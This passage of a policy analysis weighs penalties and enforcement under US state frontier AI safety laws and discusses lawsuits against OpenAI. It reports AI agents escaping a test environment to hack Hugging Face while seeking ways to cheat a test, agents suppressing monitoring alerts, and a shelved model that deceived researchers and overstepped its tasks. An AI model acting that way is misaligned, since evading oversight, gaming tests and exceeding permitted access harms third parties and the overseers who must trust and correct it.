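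The yearly audit in Illinois is likely to cost more. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that audits under an earlier version of SB 53 start only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. If few firms can do the work, they may charge a lot for it. Suppose an audit costs $2 million in fees and staff time. A $1 million penalty would not deter a company from skipping its first audit even if the state were certain to catch it. The $3 million cap for later violations would deter it only if the probability of a penalty were above two-thirds.

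### The value of keeping an incident private

An incident report takes little time to write, but the facts in it may be damaging. One way to estimate the gain from hiding them is to calculate the profit on sales the company would lose if they became public. A loss of a tenth of a percent of one quarter's revenue would be $17 million for Anthropic. At the company's adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, the lost profit would be about $2.5 million. The real loss could be larger because the company has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it.

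California's confidentiality rules reduce this gain because reporting an incident to the state does not automatically reveal it to customers. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about them. If a report makes it 20 percentage points more likely that the facts become public, the company gains about $500,000 by staying silent, which is still twice the expected penalty of $250,000.

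The gain could be much higher just before a company goes public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.01 percent fall would cost shareholders $140 million. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so hiding a serious incident then would also carry a legal risk that the state caps do not limit.

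### Duties that can delay a model

Since the three state laws do not forbid dangerous releases, the expensive duties come mainly from the developer's own framework, which may promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, or to restrict its use inside the company until staff have tested it. If the company breaks such a promise to release a model earlier, its gain is roughly

weeks saved × weekly sales that depend on the model × share of those sales left after the cost of serving customers.

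OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $250 million a week. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the rise to demand for its recent models and business products, so any single model accounts for only part of it. If one model brings in a tenth of the increase, or $25 million a week, and 40 percent remains after computing costs, each week of delay costs OpenAI $10 million. An expected penalty of $250,000 would then cancel the gain from releasing the model about four hours early.

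These assumptions could easily be wrong. Some customers would buy the model a month later, and new models can also reduce revenue. Anthropic said that price cuts accompanying new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. But a delay can also have lasting costs if customers move to a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals' models. Even if the estimate of $10 million a week is ten times too high, a four-week delay costs $4 million, more than either cap.

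Limits on internal use can be expensive too. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research (described in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If employees cannot use a new model until it has passed its tests, their other work may slow down. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so a restriction that wasted a thousandth of that would cost $1.3 million a week.

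A company that skips a safety test saves the cost of the test and any delay, but it also takes on part of the extra risk. According to the prospectus, the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, and that the catastrophe would cost the company $100 billion. The company's expected loss is $10 million, which is 40 times the expected penalty and equal to the cost of a week's delay in the OpenAI example. A company that accepted these numbers would therefore run a test lasting several days even if there were no penalty. But if its managers estimated the added risk at one in a million, they would expect a loss of only $100,000. They would also have no financial reason to consider harm to others beyond what the company could be made to pay.

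The following table shows how large a penalty would have to be to cancel each of these illustrative gains.

| Violation | Source of the gain | Illustrative gain | Penalty needed at a 25% penalty probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out required documents | Staff time that the law adds | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| Hiding an incident from the state | Lower risk of losing sales | $500,000 | $2 million |
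| Skipping an Illinois audit | Fees and staff time | $2 million | $8 million |
| Releasing a model four weeks early, against the framework | Profit on earlier sales | $40 million | $160 million |

Only the first of these penalties fits under the $1 million cap.

### What the companies' support for the Illinois law suggests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill suggests that they did not expect it to cost them much. It is weak evidence of what the first of the state AI safety laws cost them, because Illinois added little except the audit to what California and New York already required. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to the *Daily Herald*, and a company is unlikely to follow different safety practices in each of them.

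A company may also support a costly duty because its competitors will have to meet it too. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company loses fewer customers from a delay if its rivals also have to wait, so the gain from a violation is smaller when everyone else complies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

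Politics may also have played a part. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for federal law to override a patchwork of state rules. A company with that aim has reason to prefer very similar state laws, since they could serve as a model for Congress. Finally, a developer can fairly easily accept a duty to follow its own framework, because it decides how much to promise in it.

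### The incentive to promise less

If a promise in its framework becomes expensive, a developer can keep it, break it or change it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company $40 million, and that openly weakening it would cost $5 million in criticism and lost business. Under a $1 million cap, breaking the promise would be cheapest, with an expected cost of $250,000 counting only the fine. Under a $200 million cap, that expected cost would rise to $50 million, so the company would weaken the promise instead. The company would not keep the original promise under either cap, but the higher one would let the public learn of the change and challenge the company's reasons. Making the company delay the model would also require a minimum standard for frameworks.

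California's legislators instead made SB 53 less demanding. The July 2025 version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures and other safeguards "in specific detail". The version the committee considered in September required them only to describe how they approach each topic on a list. This reduced the cost of compliance but also made it easier to write a framework that commits the developer to very little.

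Anthropic weakened an important promise in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with published roadmaps of goals, and the company grades its own progress on them.

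The timing fits the incentive to promise less, but the state penalty is unlikely to have been the main reason. Judging by its later growth, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or some $370 million a week. A pause in development would not have stopped sales of existing models, but if it had reduced revenue by even 1 percent, it would have cost $3.7 million a week. The company thus had a much stronger reason to drop the promise than a possible $1 million penalty. The policy was also voluntary and predated the state laws, so California might not have been able to enforce it. A developer can keep its more ambitious aims in a voluntary policy and promise less in the framework the law requires, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both.

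### Costs that companies accept without a large fine

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated*, the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. At the illustrative figure of $10 million a week, even a month without the model would have cost the company far more than California's cap.

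This is good evidence that a large developer will sometimes hold back a model when the fine alone gives it little reason to. But the decision was easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it still had new products to sell. It was also easier because a model that ignores instructions and uses apps without permission is a poor product as well as a safety risk, and customers would notice and might leave. A developer has less commercial reason to hold back a model whose danger its customers would never see, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon. The public also rarely learns of models that companies release despite disappointing safety tests, so one well-known cancellation does not show how often companies make the cautious choice.

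Anthropic accepted a different kind of loss in February 2026, when it refused terms that would let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and of customers delaying purchases or going elsewhere. The company faced no safety fine and could have avoided the conflict by agreeing to the government's terms. Its principles or its reputation evidently outweighed a large cost in this dispute, but they did not stop it from dropping its costly commitment to pause development in the same month.

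## Working out how large the total penalty can become

In the earlier example of a model released four weeks too soon, it would take a penalty of $160 million to cancel the developer's gain of $40 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove at least 160 violations to reach that total. The cap limits the total penalty only once a court has fixed the unit of violation, which is what it counts as a single violation. That unit could be a document, a day, a model or an affected person, and the choice determines whether one early release can contain 160 violations.

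An attorney general can also sue under older, more general laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection and nuisance laws. The maximum penalty for each violation is far lower under these laws than under the frontier AI laws, but the number of violations can be far higher.

### Counting under the three frontier AI laws

The three penalty clauses don't define what counts as one violation, but some cases are fairly easy. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk in the transparency report for a new model, and to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally. If a developer did neither, a court would probably find two violations, because the duties involve different documents and different readers.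 Counting violations is harder when a single kind of failure affects several models or lasts for months.

Suppose a developer releases three models on the same day and omits the risk summary from all three transparency reports. Each summary should have covered four categories of risk, and all three summaries stay missing for 100 days. The table shows the largest possible penalty under five ways of counting violations. It assumes that in New York and Illinois every violation after the first carries the $3 million cap, even if they are all part of one lawsuit.

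| What counts as one violation | Violations | California | New York or Illinois, each | All three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $17 million |
| Each risk category for each model | 12 | $12 million | $34 million | $80 million |
| Each day | 100 | $100 million | $298 million | $696 million |
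| Each day for each model | 300 | $300 million | $898 million | $2.1 billion |

If each state counts n violations, the maximum penalty is n million dollars in California and 3n − 2 million dollars each in New York and Illinois, for a total of 7n − 4 million dollars. With a 25 percent penalty probability in every state, these penalties would deter a developer that gains up to $4.25 million from this failure if the states count by model, or up to $174 million if they count by day. Counting by day instead of by model raises the total about fortyfold, a larger change than the tenfold cut that legislators in California and New York made to the caps.

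The word "later" in the New York and Illinois caps adds another uncertainty. A court could decide that a violation counts as "later" only if the company has already lost a case over an earlier one. The $1 million cap would then apply to every violation in a first lawsuit, and the combined maximum for 100 daily violations would fall from $696 million to $300 million.

Penalties from all three states can be added together only from January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and only if Congress has not overridden them. A developer normally publishes one transparency report for the whole country, so a single omission can then break three laws. The attorneys general might still divide enforcement among themselves or settle jointly for less than the three penalties combined.

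Of the five ways to count violations, counting by model has the most support in SB 53's wording. The law requires a transparency report with each new model, so each release creates a new duty. Counting by risk category has less support because the developer owes one report that covers several topics. If a court counted by category, a developer with a detailed framework could face more violations for the same omission than one with a short framework.

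One good argument for counting violations by day is that it gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason to publish its report as soon as possible. If a missing report is a single violation however long it stays missing, waiting another month increases the penalty only if a court judges the violation more severe because of the delay, and even then only up to the cap.

However, the wording of the laws suggests that these penalties are not counted daily. Legislators in New York and Illinois wrote a daily penalty for missing ownership statements, so they knew how to write one when they wanted it. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act also wrote the daily count into their bill. In California, a daily count would after ten days restore the $10 million maximum that legislators had given up as a concession, and a judge might well doubt that they intended this.

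Other violations are also hard to count. If a developer repeats a false claim about its safety tests in five blog posts, a court could count one violation or five. If it promises in its framework to test every model before its staff use it and then breaks that promise for a month, a court could count one violation in total, or one for each model, day or use. Counting each use would produce an enormous total at a company whose employees run thousands of AI agents, so a court would probably be reluctant to do so.

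In February 2026, in an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could expose the company to "millions of dollars in fines". California caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so a penalty of several million over one release would require a court to find more than one violation.

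### Counting under the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint* against the carmaker Hyundai describes the penalties as mandatory and due "for each act of unfair competition". A court that finds a violation must therefore impose some penalty, though it can choose an amount below the maximum.

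At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal a single $1 million penalty under SB 53, and 64,000 would equal the $160 million in the early-release example. A court that counts documents or decisions would not find that many violations. But consumer-protection cases often concern statements made to many people, and a court may count each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. A company that misled 64,000 customers could then owe $160 million. The low amount per violation suits a law that covers everything from a small shop's false advertisement to a national campaign, because the total grows with the number of people affected.

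SB 53, by contrast, sets a high penalty per violation, but a developer can breach its duties only a few times a year. The maximum total can therefore be smaller than under the general cap, even though SB 53's cap per violation is 400 times as high.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were running on experimental models and should have stayed inside a closed testing environment. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Lecher (2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*), there were 700 agents and no human directed them.

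OpenAI said the models had been looking for information that would help them cheat on a test, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing data or models, according to News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

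Before California sued, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

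Bonta was one of the officials who allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, and in return OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. An agreement like this can give a state another basis for legal action, but few other developers have had to sign one.

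### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, its main for-profit company. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and was entirely foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing them in a flawed environment. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account,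 OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The state also alleges deception. OpenAI had assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state says these assurances were misleading because the company did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

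Bonta presents the break-in as part of a pattern. The complaint describes similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records, as well as an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the true number could be higher, because the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

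Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Such disclosures help regulators and other developers, but if they mainly increase a company's legal exposure, its lawyers may advise it to publish less, especially where the law does not require publication.

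Bonta is asking for four things:

- **Civil penalties.** News Made Clear, which uses AI to research its articles, puts the amount at $2,500 for each violation the state proves.
- **An injunction.** The court would order OpenAI to stop the practices that the state considers unlawful.
- **Abatement of a public nuisance.** A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community at large, and abatement means removing it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure and the public.
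- **Surrender of profits.** OpenAI would have to give up whatever it earned from the risky practices.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

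Some of the allegations resemble violations that SB 53 penalises. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its frontier AI framework, the company may have breached the framework. If its assurances about monitoring and secure testing were false, they could count as misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A penalty for failing to report the attack looks less likely, because loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and press accounts mention no deaths or injuries. The separate rule on models that deceive their developer requires no injury, but the state would have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

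In August, after the attack, OpenAI argued that SB 53 was too weak and asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Constantin says OpenAI had once fought the law, but Brookings found that the company had not opposed the bill.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. He added that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. In August, OpenAI had already announced better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet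 access and more computing power for monitoring its models.

The claim of unequal treatment has some force if other developers ran similar tests with similar safeguards and no state sued them. But it also weakens OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab had identified. A judge may find that the improvements since July make a broad injunction unnecessary, but they do not rebut the allegation that the company's earlier assurances were misleading.

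### The size of the penalty OpenAI could face

The same events can lead to a trivial or a very large penalty, depending on how violations are counted. The next table multiplies several possible violation counts by the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 maximum. For comparison, the last column applies SB 53's $1 million cap to the same counts, leaving aside whether SB 53 covers the conduct. The numbers of statements and customers are hypothetical.

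| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum at $2,500 each | Maximum at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 | $1 million |
| Misleading public statements | 20 | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Known losses of control | 80 | $200,000 | $80 million |
| Agents in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $700 million |
| Customers who received a misleading statement | 100,000 | $250 million | $100 billion |

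If the court counts each of the 80 known losses of control as a violation, the maximum penalty under the general law is $200,000. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in that much in less than three minutes. The penalty becomes large only if the court counts each customer as a violation, which requires the state to prove deception. Showing that the tests were dangerous is not enough, because the number of violations does not depend on how many people might have been harmed.

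The deception claim could therefore determine the size of the penalty, even though the case matters because of the dangerous testing. The state would also need to establish who received the statements. A promise in a contract or email goes to known customers, but a blog post may have reached many people who never bought anything from OpenAI, or hardly anyone.

The last column suggests that courts will not apply the same unit to both laws. A penalty of $100 billion for misleading 100,000 people would be absurd, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably prevent it. Because each violation of SB 53 is so expensive, a court is likely to choose a unit that yields fewer of them. That would limit the attorney general's ability to make up for a low cap by counting more violations.

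### Florida's suit and the other states

On 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Florida sued OpenAI. It was the first state to do so, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. The harms it alleges include encouragement of suicide, help for mass shooters and addiction among children. Four of the ten counts rest on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others allege negligence, a defective product, fraud and a public nuisance.

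Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits (PPC Land, 2026). That is four times California's general maximum, and the conduct involves far more people than a failed safety test does. The state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands of children under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. For a million users, it would be $10 billion, as much as OpenAI's worldwide revenue in the third quarter. A court would be very unlikely to impose that much.

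The suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Florida alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and benefited from those decisions. The penalty clauses in the three frontier AI laws apply only to developers, so a manager who gains from an early release risks none of their own money under those laws. A personal claim brings the manager's interests closer to the company's, unless the company pays on the manager's behalf. To win its claim against Altman, Florida will have to connect him to specific unlawful decisions, which is harder than proving that he ran the company.

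Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case about Hugging Face, and that the Canadian province of British Columbia sued over a school shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit law group had also sued the company in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. These cases make OpenAI's total legal exposure much larger than the caps in the frontier AI laws. But most of them concern harm to chatbot users, and a developer could avoid nearly all of that liability while still neglecting its duties on catastrophic risk.

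### How far general law makes up for a low cap

General law is most useful where a developer has made a public promise about safety. SB 53 helps because it requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. If a developer tells customers that it follows its framework but secretly violates it to release a model early, the state can argue that the developer deceived each customer. With 100,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $250 million instead of $1 million. At a 25 percent penalty probability, the expected penalty would be $62.5 million, enough to deter the violation that gains the company $40 million.

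A developer can reduce this risk by promising less, or by putting its promises only in documents that customers rarely read, which makes it harder for the state to show that the company misled them.

General law adds much less to the total penalty when a violation involves no statement to customers. A developer that fails to send the state its confidential assessment of internal risks has not misled its customers, so a court might find one unlawful act and impose at most $2,500. The same is true if a company conceals a critical safety incident from the state and makes no public claim about it. The frontier AI laws provide nearly all of the penalty for these violations, so their low caps matter most here.

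Surrender of profits helps more evenly, because the amount depends on the gain and not on the count. If a company that is caught loses its gain g as well as paying the penalty F, the violation is unprofitable when

p × (F + g) > g

For a gain of $40 million and a penalty probability of 25 percent, F then has to exceed $120 million instead of $160 million. Taking back the gain still cannot deter on its own, because three violators in four keep their profits. The state must also prove how much the company earned from the practice, and the profit due to weak test safeguards is hard to separate from the rest of a model's revenue. An injunction can change how the company behaves after the case, whatever the penalty, but it comes too late to prevent the violation that led to it.

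Neither the state nor the company can be sure how a court would count violations. Suppose that if the state wins, there is a 10 percent chance that the court counts 100,000 customers and a 90 percent chance that it counts 80 incidents. The average maximum penalty is then about $25.2 million. If the chance of a penalty is 25 percent, the expected penalty is about $6.3 million, which is 25 times the expected penalty for one violation of SB 53 but far below a $40 million gain. Nearly all of that $6.3 million comes from the 10 percent chance that the court counts customers. A company that thinks a court would never do so would put the expected penalty at about $50,000.

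The state could spend years in court, prove that a developer's tests were reckless and still receive only $200,000. That gives an attorney general reason to accept a settlement with modest payments and promises of better safeguards. The company also has reason to settle, because it cannot rule out a penalty a thousand times larger. If most cases end this way, courts will seldom decide what counts as one violation, and the next developer will be little better able to estimate its total penalty.

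Developers that intend to comply also face some of this uncertainty. A company can prepare for a rule that requires it to publish a document or pay up to $1 million, but it will find it much harder to predict whether a judge will consider a test environment unfair to the public or an optimistic sentence about safety misleading. Some developers will respond by improving their safeguards, and others by making their statements vaguer. Legislators could remove much of the doubt by defining the unit of violation in the frontier AI laws, for example by counting one violation per model for a missing transparency report and one per day for a known failure that the developer has not corrected.

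## Estimating the chance of being caught and penalised

Most of the calculations so far use an illustrative penalty probability of 25 percent. The laws are too new for anyone to measure the real figure yet, but we can split the probability into stages and look for evidence on each.

### Five stages

Five things have to happen before a company pays a penalty:

1. The violation leaves a trace, such as a log, an email or a gap in a published document.
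2. Someone notices the trace and tells the state, or the state notices it directly.
3. The attorney general investigates.
4. The state proves the violation, or the company concedes it.
5. A court imposes a penalty, or the company agrees to pay one.

The probability of each stage assumes that the earlier ones have already happened, and the penalty probability is the product of all five. As an invented example, suppose that 60 percent of violations leave a trace and that someone notices half of those. The attorney general investigates 70 percent of the violations that come to light and proves 80 percent of the cases. If every proved case ends in a penalty, the result is

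0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.17

With these values, about five in six violators pay nothing, even though none of the values looks very low on its own. The expected penalty under a $1 million cap is $168,000. The penalty would have to be about $238 million to cancel the $40 million gain from releasing a model four weeks early, compared with $160 million if the chance of being penalised were 25 percent.

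Small errors in the estimates for each stage also compound. If each of the first four values were a fifth lower, the penalty probability would be 7 percent, and if each were a fifth higher, it would be 35 percent. The state gains most by improving the weakest stage. If someone noticed every trace, the probability would double to 34 percent, while winning every court case would raise it only to 21 percent.

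### Visible and hidden violations

Anyone can see that a company has not published its frontier AI framework, but perhaps twenty people know when staff quietly skip a test or conceal an incident. The following table gives invented values for four kinds of violation.

| Violation | Leaves a trace | Someone notices | State investigates | State proves it | Penalty follows | Penalty probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
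| Missing public document | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Broken framework promise that shows in a model report | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Unreported internal incident | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6% |
| False risk assessment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4% |

The percentages could easily be wrong, but most reasonable changes to them would still leave a gap between public and internal violations. Companies also tend to gain least from the violations that are easiest to see. In the earlier estimates, a developer saved $125,000 by leaving out required documents, and a 36 percent chance of a $1 million penalty is more than enough to deter that. Hiding an incident gained it $500,000, and with a 6 percent chance of a penalty, the state would need to charge about $8 million to cancel that gain.

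The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence of how many incidents stay hidden. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Outsiders knew of at most a third of these incidents, even though the company was under unusually close scrutiny. Many of the incidents may have broken no law, so the fraction is only a rough guide to how often anyone notices a violation.

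Some violations may leave no usable trace even inside the company. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which a group of attorneys general sent in August about the attack, quotes reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests and that employees struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. Under SB 53, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it, so a company that monitors its models badly has less to report. The penalty for hiding incidents therefore gives a company a slight reason not to look for them, although a company that is losing control of its models has much stronger reasons to find out.

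Victims can make up for poor monitoring. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. But skipping a safety test usually harms nobody until something goes wrong. Polinsky and Shavell argue that society may need public investigators where victims do not know who harmed them. The need is greater where nobody has been harmed yet.

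### Public documents and the people who read them

Developers pay to write their frameworks and model reports, and anyone can then compare the two. But the advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

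The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done some of this checking without payment from the state. In February 2026 and again in September, it publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

The February accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

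OpenAI also called the wording of its framework "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

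Such a case could easily fail for lack of proof. OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence, explained its meaning only in the safety report for the new model, and ran the tests meant to settle the facts. A judge might hold the ambiguity against OpenAI, but an attorney general cannot count on that.

The September accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI instead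 assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. This does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, but the attorney general could then ask for the records. SB 53 separately requires each model report to include a summary of the risk assessments. If a court found one violation per model, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

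The press reported the February accusation within about a week of the model's release. It did not report the missing tiers until September, although the first of the three system cards had been public since June. Even a visible omission can go unreported for months when few people compare each new model report with the framework. A watchdog also cannot demand internal records or sue under SB 53.

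### Incident reports

The state can learn from incident reports about things that no outsider could see. The company writes each report at its own expense and sends it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026).

Two weaknesses of SB 53's reporting requirement are that the company decides whether to send the report and that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. If they are right, OpenAI could lawfully have told the Office of Emergency Services nothing about the best-known loss of control of the year.

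Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on tips from employees, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so a reader who knows of an incident will not be able to check whether the company reported it. The totals will still be useful, because if dozens of losses of control become public in a year but companies report none, either the definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are failing to report.

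### Employees

Employees are the most likely to notice a false risk assessment because they can compare it with the test results. Their information costs the state almost nothing, but an employee who reports a violation may lose their career.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers against retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees falsified results may not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

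Employees who do qualify can sue a company that retaliates, but a court can award them only an injunction and their attorneys' fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). If an engineer earning $500,000 a year lost the job after reporting a violation and needed a year to find another, these provisions would not replace the lost salary, though other employment laws may offer more. SB 53 also gives whistleblowers no share of the penalty, and under the cap even a tenth of it would be at most $100,000.

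In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. Duball, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that one of them was the company's contact with Redwood Research and METR, two organisations involved in reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and Duball does not suggest that the three had reported a violation to the state. But their colleagues may now hesitate to tell outsiders anything, including what the law allows them to report.

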